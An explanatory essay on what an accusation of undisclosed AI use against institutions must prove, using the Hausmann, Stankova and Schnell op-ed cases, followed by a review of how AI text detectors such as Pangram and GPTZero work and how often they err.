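# Evidentiary standards for accusing institutions of undisclosed AI use

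## What an accusation of undisclosed AI use has to establish

Undisclosed AI use means using generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to make a document without declaring it, where a rule, contract or other duty required a declaration. Teachers began accusing students of this soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Critics now also accuse institutions, including universities, courts, government departments, companies, journals and publishers. The evidence often starts with a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, or how much of it. A detector flags a text when its estimate crosses the threshold for labelling the text AI-written.

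The charge is hard to define because people disagree about how much AI help is acceptable. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that a majority of university faculty now use AI in some capacity, and that academics have reached no consensus on where acceptable help with writing ends and dishonesty begins. Using AI may therefore not be an offense at all, depending on the rule that applied. Two op-eds from August 2026 are a good test of this because both writers admitted using AI.

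### Two op-eds

On August 13 the *Financial Times* published a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, against the Trump administration's tariffs. Readers suspected almost at once that he had used AI, and one commented that the piece was "clearly AI". Three days after publication the newspaper put a note above the column, which is quoted in Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*. The newspaper wrote that it had learned of the use of AI "to condense a longer draft" before submission, and that its editorial code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process". Hausmann told the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, a trade newspaper for universities, that he had not known about this rule, according to *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026). The *Financial Times* began a review. Meanwhile the political scientist Brendan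 Nyhan posted screenshots of a scan by Pangram, a commercial detector, which rated the column more than 70 percent AI.

Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in an August 15 op-ed in the *San Francisco Standard* that some of her calculus students could not do middle school math and that the university should bring back the SAT in admissions. One of her reasons was that applicants now use AI to write their admissions essays, which helps explain the glee after the student newspaper ran her text through Pangram and printed the result, 33 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*, reports that a Berkeley law professor's post about the result drew close to three million views. Stankova answered that she had used AI only to help edit, and that the piece took several hundred person-hours, about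 80 of them hers. Saunders reports that the *Standard*'s spokesperson told the *Chronicle* that writers could use AI as an aid, provided that people took responsibility for whatever the paper ran.

Saunders concludes that Hausmann broke a rule and Stankova did not, but that the crowd treated them alike. Saunders openly writes with AI and so has a stake in the argument, but the comparison rests on the two outlets' own statements.

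If Stankova and Hausmann had traded newspapers, Stankova's editing would have fallen under the *Financial Times* ban. Going by its spokesperson's account, the *Standard* would have allowed Hausmann's condensing, provided he stood behind the result. Pangram's readings would have been the same, because neither text would have changed.

### Four claims inside one accusation

When the accused is an institution, the accuser is really making four claims:

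1. **Use.** Somebody used generative AI to make the document.
2. **Breach.** That use went beyond what the governing rule allowed.
3. **Non-disclosure.** Somebody owed a declaration and did not make it.
4. **Attribution.** The institution answers for the use, and not only the employee or contractor who did it.

An accuser who fails to establish one of these may still have a different but fair complaint, for instance that the column is bad.

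Hausmann and Stankova conceded use, but plenty of people don't. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes an accuser who picked out a section of about 300 words from a year-old essay, which Pangram rated 100 percent AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer denied using language models to write or edit any published work, then entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, which Pangram rated 100 percent human with high confidence. The episode shows that an accuser has to specify which text AI allegedly wrote, whether a whole document or a marked passage.

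An accusation also has to specify the kind of AI use, since a model may have drafted the text or edited what a person wrote. Stanciuc described Pangram's 33 percent figure for Stankova as covering text that was "AI-generated or AI-assisted", so it did not establish whether she had used AI for more than the editing she described.

That matters for breach, since many rules treat drafting and editing differently. Hausmann's case falls between the two. He had written a longer draft, and the argument built on more than 20 years of his own research, but the model may have shaped much of the wording that readers saw. Drezner (2026), in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, calls the violation a clear ethical foul but its scope much less clear, and repeats a question from Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school: when does an editing tool become a writing tool? The answer hardly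 matters under the *Financial Times* code, which rules AI out of the writing process altogether, but it would decide the case under a rule that allowed editing and forbade drafting.

Hausmann's ignorance of the rule is a separate matter. Some rules punish only knowing violations, while under others an unknowing violation is still a breach, though ignorance affects the penalty. An accuser needs to find out which kind of rule applies before accusing anyone of cheating, and can't rely on a rule from elsewhere. Lohn and Simon (2025), in *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, a case study of the *Financial Times* co-written by one of its staff, describe news organizations' practical approaches to AI transparency as uneven.

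The breach can be the AI use itself or the failure to disclose it. The *Financial Times* code bans the use at issue in Hausmann's column outright, so declaring it would not have made the column compliant. The natural charge against him is prohibited use. Whether he also owed his editors a declaration depends on what he agreed to when he submitted the piece. In other cases the use is acceptable and the only offense is not disclosing it. Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago, admitted in September 2026 that a language model had helped with hundreds of his papers that year, without clear disclosure. Palmer reports that SSRN, a site where scholars post papers before publication, removed his articles. Polson maintained that the models had only enhanced his pursuit of original ideas. Even if that is true, it answers a complaint about originality, not the one about disclosure.

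Attribution is the claim that accusers most often take for granted. Readers of Hausmann's column blamed the *Financial Times* for publishing "slop", and one mentioned his Harvard affiliation. But he wrote the column under his own name, not on Harvard's behalf, and according to the newspaper's note, the condensing was done before he submitted it. On those facts, neither institution used AI, and the *Financial Times* at most failed to catch someone else using it.

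Santiago Schnell's case is harder. Schnell was provost of Dartmouth College, its chief academic officer, when *Semafor* reported in August 2026 that Pangram rated one of his *Washington Post* essays 100 percent AI-generated. Schnell disputed that characterization and said he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. The student newspaper then scanned nine professional articles he had published that year and got an overall figure of 96 percent, according to *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026). Because Schnell published the articles in his own name, they are evidence about a senior officer and do not show that a chatbot wrote Dartmouth's policies or letters.

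Palmer also cites a 2026 survey in which 65 percent of chief academic officers said they use AI to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. Those messages go out on the institution's behalf, so they would be easy to attribute to it. It would be harder to find a rule that required anyone to disclose the AI use.

When a consultant drafts a report with AI and a ministry publishes it, the consultant's conduct can be attributed to the ministry only if the ministry asked for the AI drafting, knew about it, or issued the report as its own work under a duty to say how it was made. Otherwise, the ministry may have been deceived too.

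### "Permitted" against "prohibited"

Most AI detectors were built to determine whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (September 2026), Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia of York University in Toronto argue that this is the wrong test for any body that has to enforce a rule. They use the example of peer review, in which researchers confidentially assess papers that others have submitted to a journal or conference. Most conferences would allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and then ask a model to correct the English. A reviewer who pastes the confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot breaks the rules, even if they then write every word of the review unaided. A detector would rate the first reviewer as more suspicious than the second.

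Their remedy is to change the hypotheses. A statistical test sets a null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, against an alternative. In ordinary detection these are "a human wrote the text" and "an AI wrote the text". Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia replace them with:

- H₀: the author produced the document through a workflow that the governing policy permits.
- H₁: the author produced it through a workflow that the policy prohibits.

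A "workflow" here is the whole sequence of steps, human and machine, that led to the document. Writing V for the event that the workflow violated the policy, the quantity to estimate is

P(V | x, d, t, ρ, π, e),

the probability of a violation given the document x, the domain d, the task t, the person's role ρ, the policy π that applies to that combination, and any further evidence e, such as drafts, tool logs or a disclosure form. An ordinary detector sees only x. Leave out π and the question has no definite answer, because the same document can be compliant in one place and a violation in another.

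The three leading machine learning conferences show how real this is. Their 2026 rules, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia report them, differ as follows:

| Conference | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Need not document spell checking, grammar suggestions, editing help or basic code assistance; should describe a model that forms an important, original or non-standard part of the method | May use only a model that the conference has sanctioned, and only on papers where it specifically allows this |
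| ICML | May use generative AI to assist with writing or research | Fall under one of two policies: no language models at all, or privacy-compliant help with comprehension and polish but no delegation of judgment |
| ICLR | Must declare any use of a language model, in the paper and on the submission form | Remain responsible for whatever a model contributes |

Using a model to fix a paper's grammar without disclosing it is allowed at NeurIPS but counts as undisclosed AI use at ICLR.

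The new hypotheses also help with the two op-eds. The *Financial Times* permits no AI in the writing, so a high detector reading counts fairly directly toward a breach. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept ordinary detection as the right tool for a "no AI-generated content" policy, which they treat as a special case. The *Standard* permits AI assistance, so a reading of 33 percent is about what one would expect from an author who followed the rule. Because that reading fits both hypotheses equally well, it doesn't help distinguish them.

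In their model policy, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia place in a gray zone the case where a reviewer writes bullet points and a model expands them into a full review. The judgment may still be the reviewer's, or the model may have added criticisms and shifted the emphasis. They recommend that a conference either settle such cases explicitly in its policy or treat them as a separate class, with a request for disclosure as the default response. Hausmann's condensing is nearly the reverse of this case, and a newspaper with a less absolute code would have had to decide how to treat it.

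How much an accuser must infer depends on the available evidence. An accuser who has only the document can see little of the workflow and must rely on indirect signs. A disclosure form narrows the possibilities, and records from approved tools narrow them further. If a trusted log shows the reviewer uploading the manuscript, the accuser can rely on that record and doesn't need a detector.

The proposal has obvious drawbacks, most of which the paper acknowledges. Policies are ambiguous, people hide what they do, and records of how someone worked expose confidential material and half-formed thoughts. The paper also reports no experiment, so its central prediction, that evidence about workflow will separate permitted help from prohibited delegation much better than the document alone, still needs testing. But these difficulties don't justify relying on the document alone, because detecting AI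 use more accurately doesn't show whether that use broke the rules. For accusations against institutions, the bigger gap is attribution. Conferences can mostly ignore it because they deal with named authors and reviewers, but someone accusing a ministry has to establish it.

### Who must prove it, and how firmly

The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker. The party that bears it, normally the accuser, loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production is the smaller duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and it can pass to the other side even though the burden of proof does not move.

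Suppose a journal accuses an author of submitting an AI-drafted paper against its rules, and produces the rule and a flag on the paper. The journal may then fairly expect the author to respond. If the author produces a version history showing the text growing over three weeks, the journal has to answer that evidence, perhaps by pointing to long passages that were added all at once. If the editors still can't tell who is right, the accusation fails.

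Informal accusations rarely go this way. When faced with a stranger's screenshot, DeBoer expected that a bare denial "wasn't going to fly with other people", and paid for a Pangram license to look for contrary evidence. In effect, the accused took on the burden of proof, though nobody had argued that the accused should bear it.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before finding against the accused. Three standards are common. Most civil lawsuits use the balance of probabilities, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Americans call this preponderance of the evidence. Clear and convincing evidence, mainly an American standard, requires that the claim be highly probable, and many US states use it for civil fraud. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put numbers on "highly probable" or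 "reasonable doubt", but commentators who try often suggest about 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent or more for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The accusation combines four claims, so doubts about each one add to the doubt about the whole. If an accuser can show each claim to a probability of 80 percent, and the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Each claim meets the balance of probabilities, but the accusation as a whole is probably false. Courts usually apply the standard to each part of a claim separately, and legal theorists have long argued about whether they should. The odds are better in real cases, because the claims tend to be correlated and some are close to certain (nobody disputes the wording of the *Financial Times* code). Still, an accuser who has excellent evidence of use but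 only guesses about the other claims has a weak case.

The standard can also rise with the stakes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of responses: no action, a request for clarification, a request for a structured disclosure, human review and a sanction. Each step requires more evidence than the last, and a detector report alone is never enough for a sanction. They also want the enforcing body to set the rate of false accusations it will tolerate before it sees any cases, because they think nobody can choose that number honestly afterwards. This seems right, and most newspapers and universities could do it now without new technology.

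### When the accused is an institution

A student accused of using AI often faces an accuser who also decides the case. John Paul Rollert described professors becoming judge, jury and executioner in an article in *The Atlantic*. Collins (2026), in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, objects that Rollert never asks how good their evidence is. Institutions are seldom in the student's position. Their accuser may be a reporter or an annoyed reader with no power to decide the case, and they often investigate themselves, as the *Financial Times* did with Hausmann's column and Dartmouth did with its provost.

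An institution also has more records than a student, who may have a version history and some notes. A university or a company can usually look up drafts, emails, software accounts and contracts that outsiders cannot see. That is a good reason to shift the burden of production to the institution quickly once an accuser has offered more than a hunch. Whether the burden of proof should also shift is harder to settle and more contested. Some records are unfit for release, such as a court's draft judgments and a journal's confidential reviews, which would show how a text was produced but also expose people unconnected to the accusation.

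When a public body takes away someone's benefit or rules against them in court, it owes them reasons, which a columnist doesn't owe readers. That duty might require it to be open about AI use even where no AI policy exists. The accuser still has to identify the duty, since disclosure laws vary widely in what they cover. Institutions also have a weaker obligation to be consistent. Students and faculty at Dartmouth complained of a double standard in the college's AI policies. A double standard doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, but a college that disciplines students over AI can't easily dismiss such a complaint.

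Individual people write an institution's documents, and they can lose their jobs over an accusation that names only their employer. Schnell resigned in October 2026, the day after an internal review committee found that he had undermined the college's "culture of integrity, honesty, and respect". Reed Albergotti, the *Semafor* editor who first reported the flag on Schnell's essay, later wrote that he had hoped the story would lead to "some smart questions" and that the resignation was a mistake.

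## How AI text detectors work and how often they are wrong

Pangram scored Stankova's op-ed at 33 percent and Schnell's articles at 96 percent using only the finished text. The weight such scores deserve depends on how the program produces them and how well it performs on texts whose origin is known.

### From a text to a verdict

Many of the detectors that appeared soon after ChatGPT measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. Models favor probable words, so low perplexity suggested that a model had written the text. The leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers, neural networks that learn the difference between human and AI text from labelled examples. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui et al., 2026) describes how one of these detectors works. Everyone who wrote the paper works or has worked for the company that sells the detector, so it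 is a better guide to GPTZero's design than to how it compares with its rivals.

Developers train a detector's neural network on large collections of human and AI text on comparable subjects. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI examples mostly essays, the network would learn to tell reviews from essays. In a 2024 technical report, Pangram's founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, describe making a "synthetic mirror" of a human text by asking a model to write about the same topic at about the same length. They run the trained network over a much larger body of human writing, make mirrors of the texts it wrongly flags, and train again, which lowers the false positive rate. Formatting can skew a network's results just as subject matter can, and GPTZero's developers look for such accidental clues before training. They also let users dispute a result, and use clusters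 of disputed documents to find the kinds of writing their training data lack.

Detectors need separate training examples of edited text. Pangram makes them by asking models to edit human texts to different degrees. GPTZero's developers ask a model to improve a human text's grammar, spelling or clarity, then measure how many characters changed. They discard pairs with very small changes, because these would teach the network to flag human writing, and pairs with very large ones, because the result is too much like text the model wrote from scratch. They call the rest "polished" text and class it as AI. A person who wrote every sentence of a report and then had a model polish it can therefore get an "AI" verdict that is correct by GPTZero's definition, though most readers would take it to mean that a chatbot wrote the report.

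The software splits a long document into stretches called windows, and the network scores each one. (Pangram version 3.1 needed at least 75 words, according to Pangram.) Developers set thresholds for interpreting the scores. In Pangram version 3.3, scores run from 0 to 1, and a score up to 0.25 counts as human, up to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, up to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI (Pangram, 2026). The software then combines the window results into a verdict on the whole document. GPTZero's method takes an average, median or maximum (it is unclear from the paper which), then applies an adjustment that reduces false positives.

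Both products can return "mixed", for a document with human and AI parts. Adam and colleagues give a good reason for having this third class. With only two, a score of 50 percent could mean that the detector is certain about half the text or half certain about all of it. Plenty of readers still mix these up. deBoer complains that many people take Pangram's "100% AI" for complete certainty, when the percentage is the share of the text that Pangram labels AI-written. Pangram reports confidence separately, and according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a software vendor's blog post, the company's own documentation warns that this "is not a calibrated probability estimate". The same post gives the formula for the window score in Pangram 4:

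score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

A window scores 0.5 whether the network rates it as certainly AI-assisted or as equally likely to be pure AI or pure human, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The percentage of a document reported as AI also depends on how its windows are counted. Pangram's *Inference API*, a guide for programmers, shows a sample result with seven AI-generated windows, two AI-assisted and one human. Counting only the AI-generated windows makes that document 70 percent AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every window not labelled human, which would make it 90 percent. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counts assisted text as half, which would make it about 80 percent. An accuser who quotes a percentage should say which method produced it.

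### The limit that overlap sets

Some human and AI texts are so alike that no detector, however well engineered, can tell them apart. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Santiago Schnell resigned as Dartmouth's provost, so he is hardly neutral about Pangram, but the result is standard statistical decision theory.

Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human source produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI source produces it. The best any detector can do with x is to name the likelier source. If the two sources are equally common, the smallest possible average error is

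½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ [1 − TV(P_H, P_A)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that all writing is quirky, plain or polished. People write quirky prose 60 percent of the time, plain prose 30 percent and polished prose 10 percent, while a model's figures are 5, 25 and 70 percent. The detector with the lowest average error flags only polished prose. It wrongly flags 10 percent of human texts and misses 30 percent of AI texts, for an average error of 20 percent. That average is half the sum of the smaller percentage in each category (5 + 25 + 10). A different threshold could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but could not bring the average below 20 percent.

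This result does not show that detection is hopeless, though some people cite it that way. The same mathematics implies that a detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed TV. In the example, the difference is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points and TV is 0.6. If a detector catches 97 percent of the AI texts in a test and flags almost none of the human ones, TV for the two sources in that test must be about 0.97 or higher, where 1 means complete separation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to disbelieve a good test result. A bad result doesn't prove that the detector has reached the limit, because a better detector might have done better.

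The limit on detector accuracy also varies. Extra text can only help an ideal detector, so a long report should be easier to classify than a single paragraph. Prompting a model to write in a particular author's style makes its text more like that author's. Human writing also varies, since a novelist, a lawyer and a schoolchild all write differently. Human writers are now adapting to detectors as well. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, who runs drafts through the detector Pangram before publication and has rewritten original sentences in the hope of passing.

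### Wholly human and wholly AI text

Detectors are hard to compare because each company sets its own threshold, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), two University of Chicago economists with no stake in any detector, address this in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* by setting a cap on false positives, for example 0.5 percent, adjusting each detector's threshold to meet it, and then comparing how much AI text each one catches. An institution can do the same, which amounts to following Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's advice to decide on a tolerable rate of false accusations before seeing any cases.

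The economists collected 1,992 human-written passages, all from before 2020, from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The economists then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, on all the texts. A 0.5 percent cap on false flags allows nine among the 1,992 human passages. Pangram was the only detector that met this cap and still caught nearly all the AI text. The open-source detector did about as well as guessing on most kinds of text.

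In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested AI detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI also had three frontier models write 297 passages from short, ordinary prompts, and no detector missed more than two.

The largest test that appears independent is by Desai and colleagues, who work mostly at the University of Maryland, though Pangram's founder, Emi, is a co-author. They pooled public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, web text and academic writing, including 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of these documents and caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Because the datasets are public, developers may have trained their detectors on some of the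 same documents. To check for this, Desai and colleagues ran the detectors on 200 stories published or generated by models after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent compared with the other fiction.

The table compares these results with those of a test in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), which used scientific abstracts from 2013–15, before ChatGPT. The last column gives the highest actual false positive rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence. When a test produces no false flags, this rate is about 3 divided by the number of texts.

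| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | True rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 495 | 19 | 5.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 306 | 0 | 1% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 306 | 0 | 1% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,687 | 1 | 0.05% |

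Epoch AI's figures are a little less certain than they look, since it took five passages from each writer. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives Pangram's own false positive rate for version 4 as 0.0041 percent, or about one human text in 24,000, which is lower than any figure in the table. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one false flag among Desai's 9,687 documents. Their result fits that rate, but would also fit one several times higher.

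Vendors' comparisons warrant more caution. Adam and colleagues, who chose the test and sell GPTZero, report that GPTZero matched or beat every rival on five kinds of text, and that Pangram caught less than 90 percent of the AI text in some of them.

The last row of the table is a general-purpose Google model. Desai and colleagues gave it a plain instruction and one text at a time. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now match Pangram at this task, so an accuser no longer needs specialist software. But other models do much worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model from around November 2026, mislabelled the prose of about 14 percent of the human documents in a smaller sample. When Karr and colleagues tried GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, it flagged 47 percent of the abstracts from 2013–15. A chatbot's judgment that a text is AI-written can therefore be decent evidence or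 nearly worthless, depending on the model.

Unlike Pangram, these models explain their verdicts, but an explanation can be persuasive even when its reasoning is poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person had written a text because it contained a date from before modern AI. When it used that argument on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80 percent to 35 percent.

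### Edited text and the "mixed" label

These false positive rates don't cover text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Karr and colleagues tested such text using 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract in three ways. For the lightest rewrite, it was given only the abstract and told to improve the prose. For the heaviest, it wrote a new abstract from the article.

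Pangram flagged about 97 percent of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 85 percent. With the lightest rewrites the rates were as follows:

| Period of the original abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |

Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk to honest authors who use AI within the rules. That is fair where a journal allows a model to polish the prose, but under a rule like the *Financial Times* code the same flags would be correct. Calling these edits "light" is also generous, because the instruction asked for more human-like prose and required at least some changes, without limiting the model to grammar. The experiment does show that an accuser can't tell from a flag whether a model drafted a text or rewrote one that a person had written.

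Pangram flagged 15 percent of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 9 percent. Pangram flagged 2 percent of those in chemistry and 27 percent of those in theology. Since neither detector flagged anything from 2013–15, the most likely explanation is that many recent authors used AI. Karr and colleagues rightly don't call these flags false positives, because nobody knows how the authors wrote the abstracts. They also find that scores rise with the share of long and academic words, but that analysis mixes original abstracts with AI rewrites, so it doesn't show that long words make detectors flag human writing.

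A detector has no single accuracy on co-written text, because people disagree about what counts as AI-written. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write more than 350 texts, most of them with a model's help, in an editor that logged who produced every word. One definition calls a document AI-written if the model produced more than a certain share of it. Another classifies each sentence separately, and a third counts only sentences whose prompts broke a policy. Even when we know exactly how a text was written, it can be AI-written under one definition and human-written under another, and the detectors they tested often did well under only some definitions.

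This uncertainty does the most damage when the verdict is "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector. Each applicant submitted at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The applications from 2020 to 2022 serve as a human-written control group because ChatGPT came out the day before the 2022 deadline. The table shows how many applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged by Pangram 3.1.

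| Year | "AI" only | "AI" or "mixed" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 0.5% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags raised Pangram's false positive rate for single essays from 0.1 percent or less to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent. Rates per applicant are higher because each applicant had several chances to be flagged. GPTZero's rate rose from about 1 percent of applicants to about 6 percent when Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts and stopped requiring high confidence. A few applicants in 2022 may have used earlier AI tools, but that can hardly explain the figures for 2020.

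Pangram's own data also support this. When the company introduced its assisted labels, it reported that its detector labeled 0.0064 percent of human essays fully AI-generated, 0.013 percent moderately assisted and 0.14 percent lightly assisted. Counting all three as AI use raises the false positive rate about 25-fold. However, neither Pangram nor GPTZero gave a "mixed" verdict on any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. Pangram may have improved between versions 3.1 and 3.3.2, or it may do better on well-known authors than on applicants, and the two tests can't separate these explanations. Until further testing does, a "mixed" verdict is much weaker evidence of AI use than an "AI" one.

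### Disguised text

A humanizer is software that rewrites AI text so that detectors will not flag it. After Karr and colleagues ran the rewritten abstracts through the humanizer Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than 4 percent of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that a different humanizer, StealthGPT, barely affected Pangram but did affect GPTZero and Originality.ai. The difference may be due to the humanizers, the detector versions or the short texts that Karr and colleagues used, which averaged 180 words before humanizing. Pangram says versions 3.3 and 4 of its detector resist humanizing much better than earlier versions, but Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2. They did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

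AI text can evade detectors without special software. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of the results, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Detection was worst for scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages Gemini wrote. Pangram's overall miss rate would fall to about 6 percent if "mixed" verdicts counted as detections, so counting only outright AI verdicts protects human authors but lets more imitations through.

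Because detectors can miss disguised AI text, a clean scan is poor evidence of innocence. A company accused of having a chatbot write its reports can't clear itself by publishing a "100 percent human" result, since it could have gotten that result by disguising the text. Detectors are also likely to flag an author who openly has a model tidy the prose, but unlikely to flag one who generates the whole text and disguises it.

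### The same words with different verdicts

In deBoer's experiments, Pangram rated an essay fully human but rated a passage of about 300 words from it fully AI when the passage was tested alone. Splitting that passage into smaller pieces produced pieces that Pangram rated 100 percent human. DeBoer also reports getting AI text rated human by placing it inside human text, and human text rated AI by placing it inside AI text.

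*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes similar trials of Pangram 4.1 from November 2026. Pangram put identical sentences in different categories when the text around them changed. The trials also included a 2024 article from a French journal, *L'Esprit d'Archimède*, which attributes some passages to ChatGPT. Pangram rated the full document 93 percent human, and some of the ChatGPT passages fell in windows that it labelled human with high confidence.

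The way these programs work probably explains much of this. The network scores windows of text rather than single sentences, so a sentence's label depends on its neighbors, and cutting a passage out of an essay changes where the windows fall. Short passages also carry less information. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero and Originality.ai were unsuitable for passages under 50 words, though Pangram did surprisingly well. Pangram has acknowledged a related fault in the version before 3.3, which sometimes labelled segments toward the end of AI documents of more than 2,000 words as human. It says version 3.3 greatly reduced the problem.

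This is consistent with the low false positive rates, because the testers chose their texts, including some excerpts, before seeing any scores. DeBoer's accuser, by contrast, picked one section from a long essay. Scanning many excerpts and publishing the one with the worst score gives the detector many chances to err, so the published false positive rate no longer applies. An accuser should scan the full document once and report that result along with any for an excerpt.

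Text that isn't part of the writing being tested can also change a detector's result. Isley and colleagues removed headers, formatting marks and the essay questions from admissions essays before scanning them. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7 percent, including 865 that went from AI to another label. A PDF of an official report has far more of this extra text than an admissions essay, including captions, page headers and boilerplate.

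### Second languages and other languages

The best-known evidence against detectors is from 2023. As Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays. Eighteen were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6 percent, so AI editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. The detectors erred because people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of common words, which gives their text low perplexity, and several of the detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

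The 61 percent figure, which critics still quote, comes from tests of programs that the leading companies have since replaced. Even at the time, Jiang and colleagues found no disadvantage for non-native writers when they built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The best newer evidence is the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, which found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or among those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. Applicants to a competitive American master's program write better English than most second-language writers, so the finding may not extend to weaker writers. Pangram says that version 3.3 flags fewer human texts by non-native writers than 3.2 did, which implies that some of the gap remained in 3.2.

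In the 2025 application cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones. Given the low error rates before ChatGPT, most of that gap must reflect real AI use. Where a rule bans all AI use, the flags are accurate but still affect a larger share of international applicants.

Translation blurs the categories further. Pangram reports a slight rise in false positives for human text that has been through Google Translate, which is a common way to produce official documents in several languages. For text in other languages the independent evidence is thin. Desai and colleagues left all non-English text out of their false positive count, because they suspected that some of it was machine-translated. Adam and colleagues did test 1,100 human and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. Wizwand's *AI text detection on Multilingual texts CulturaX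 and Multitude V3* tabulates the results:

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Pangram 2.0 | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| Originality.ai | 91.5% | 97.9% |

With equal numbers of human and AI texts, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts that a detector does not flag. By that calculation, the false positive rate is about 15 percent for Originality.ai and near zero for GPTZero and Pangram. The latter result is encouraging, but GPTZero ran the test, which included fewer than 50 human texts per language.

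### What an advertised accuracy rate covers

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate, but in April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53 percent on general-purpose text. Workado claimed it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint, the model was trained to classify only academic writing effectively. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

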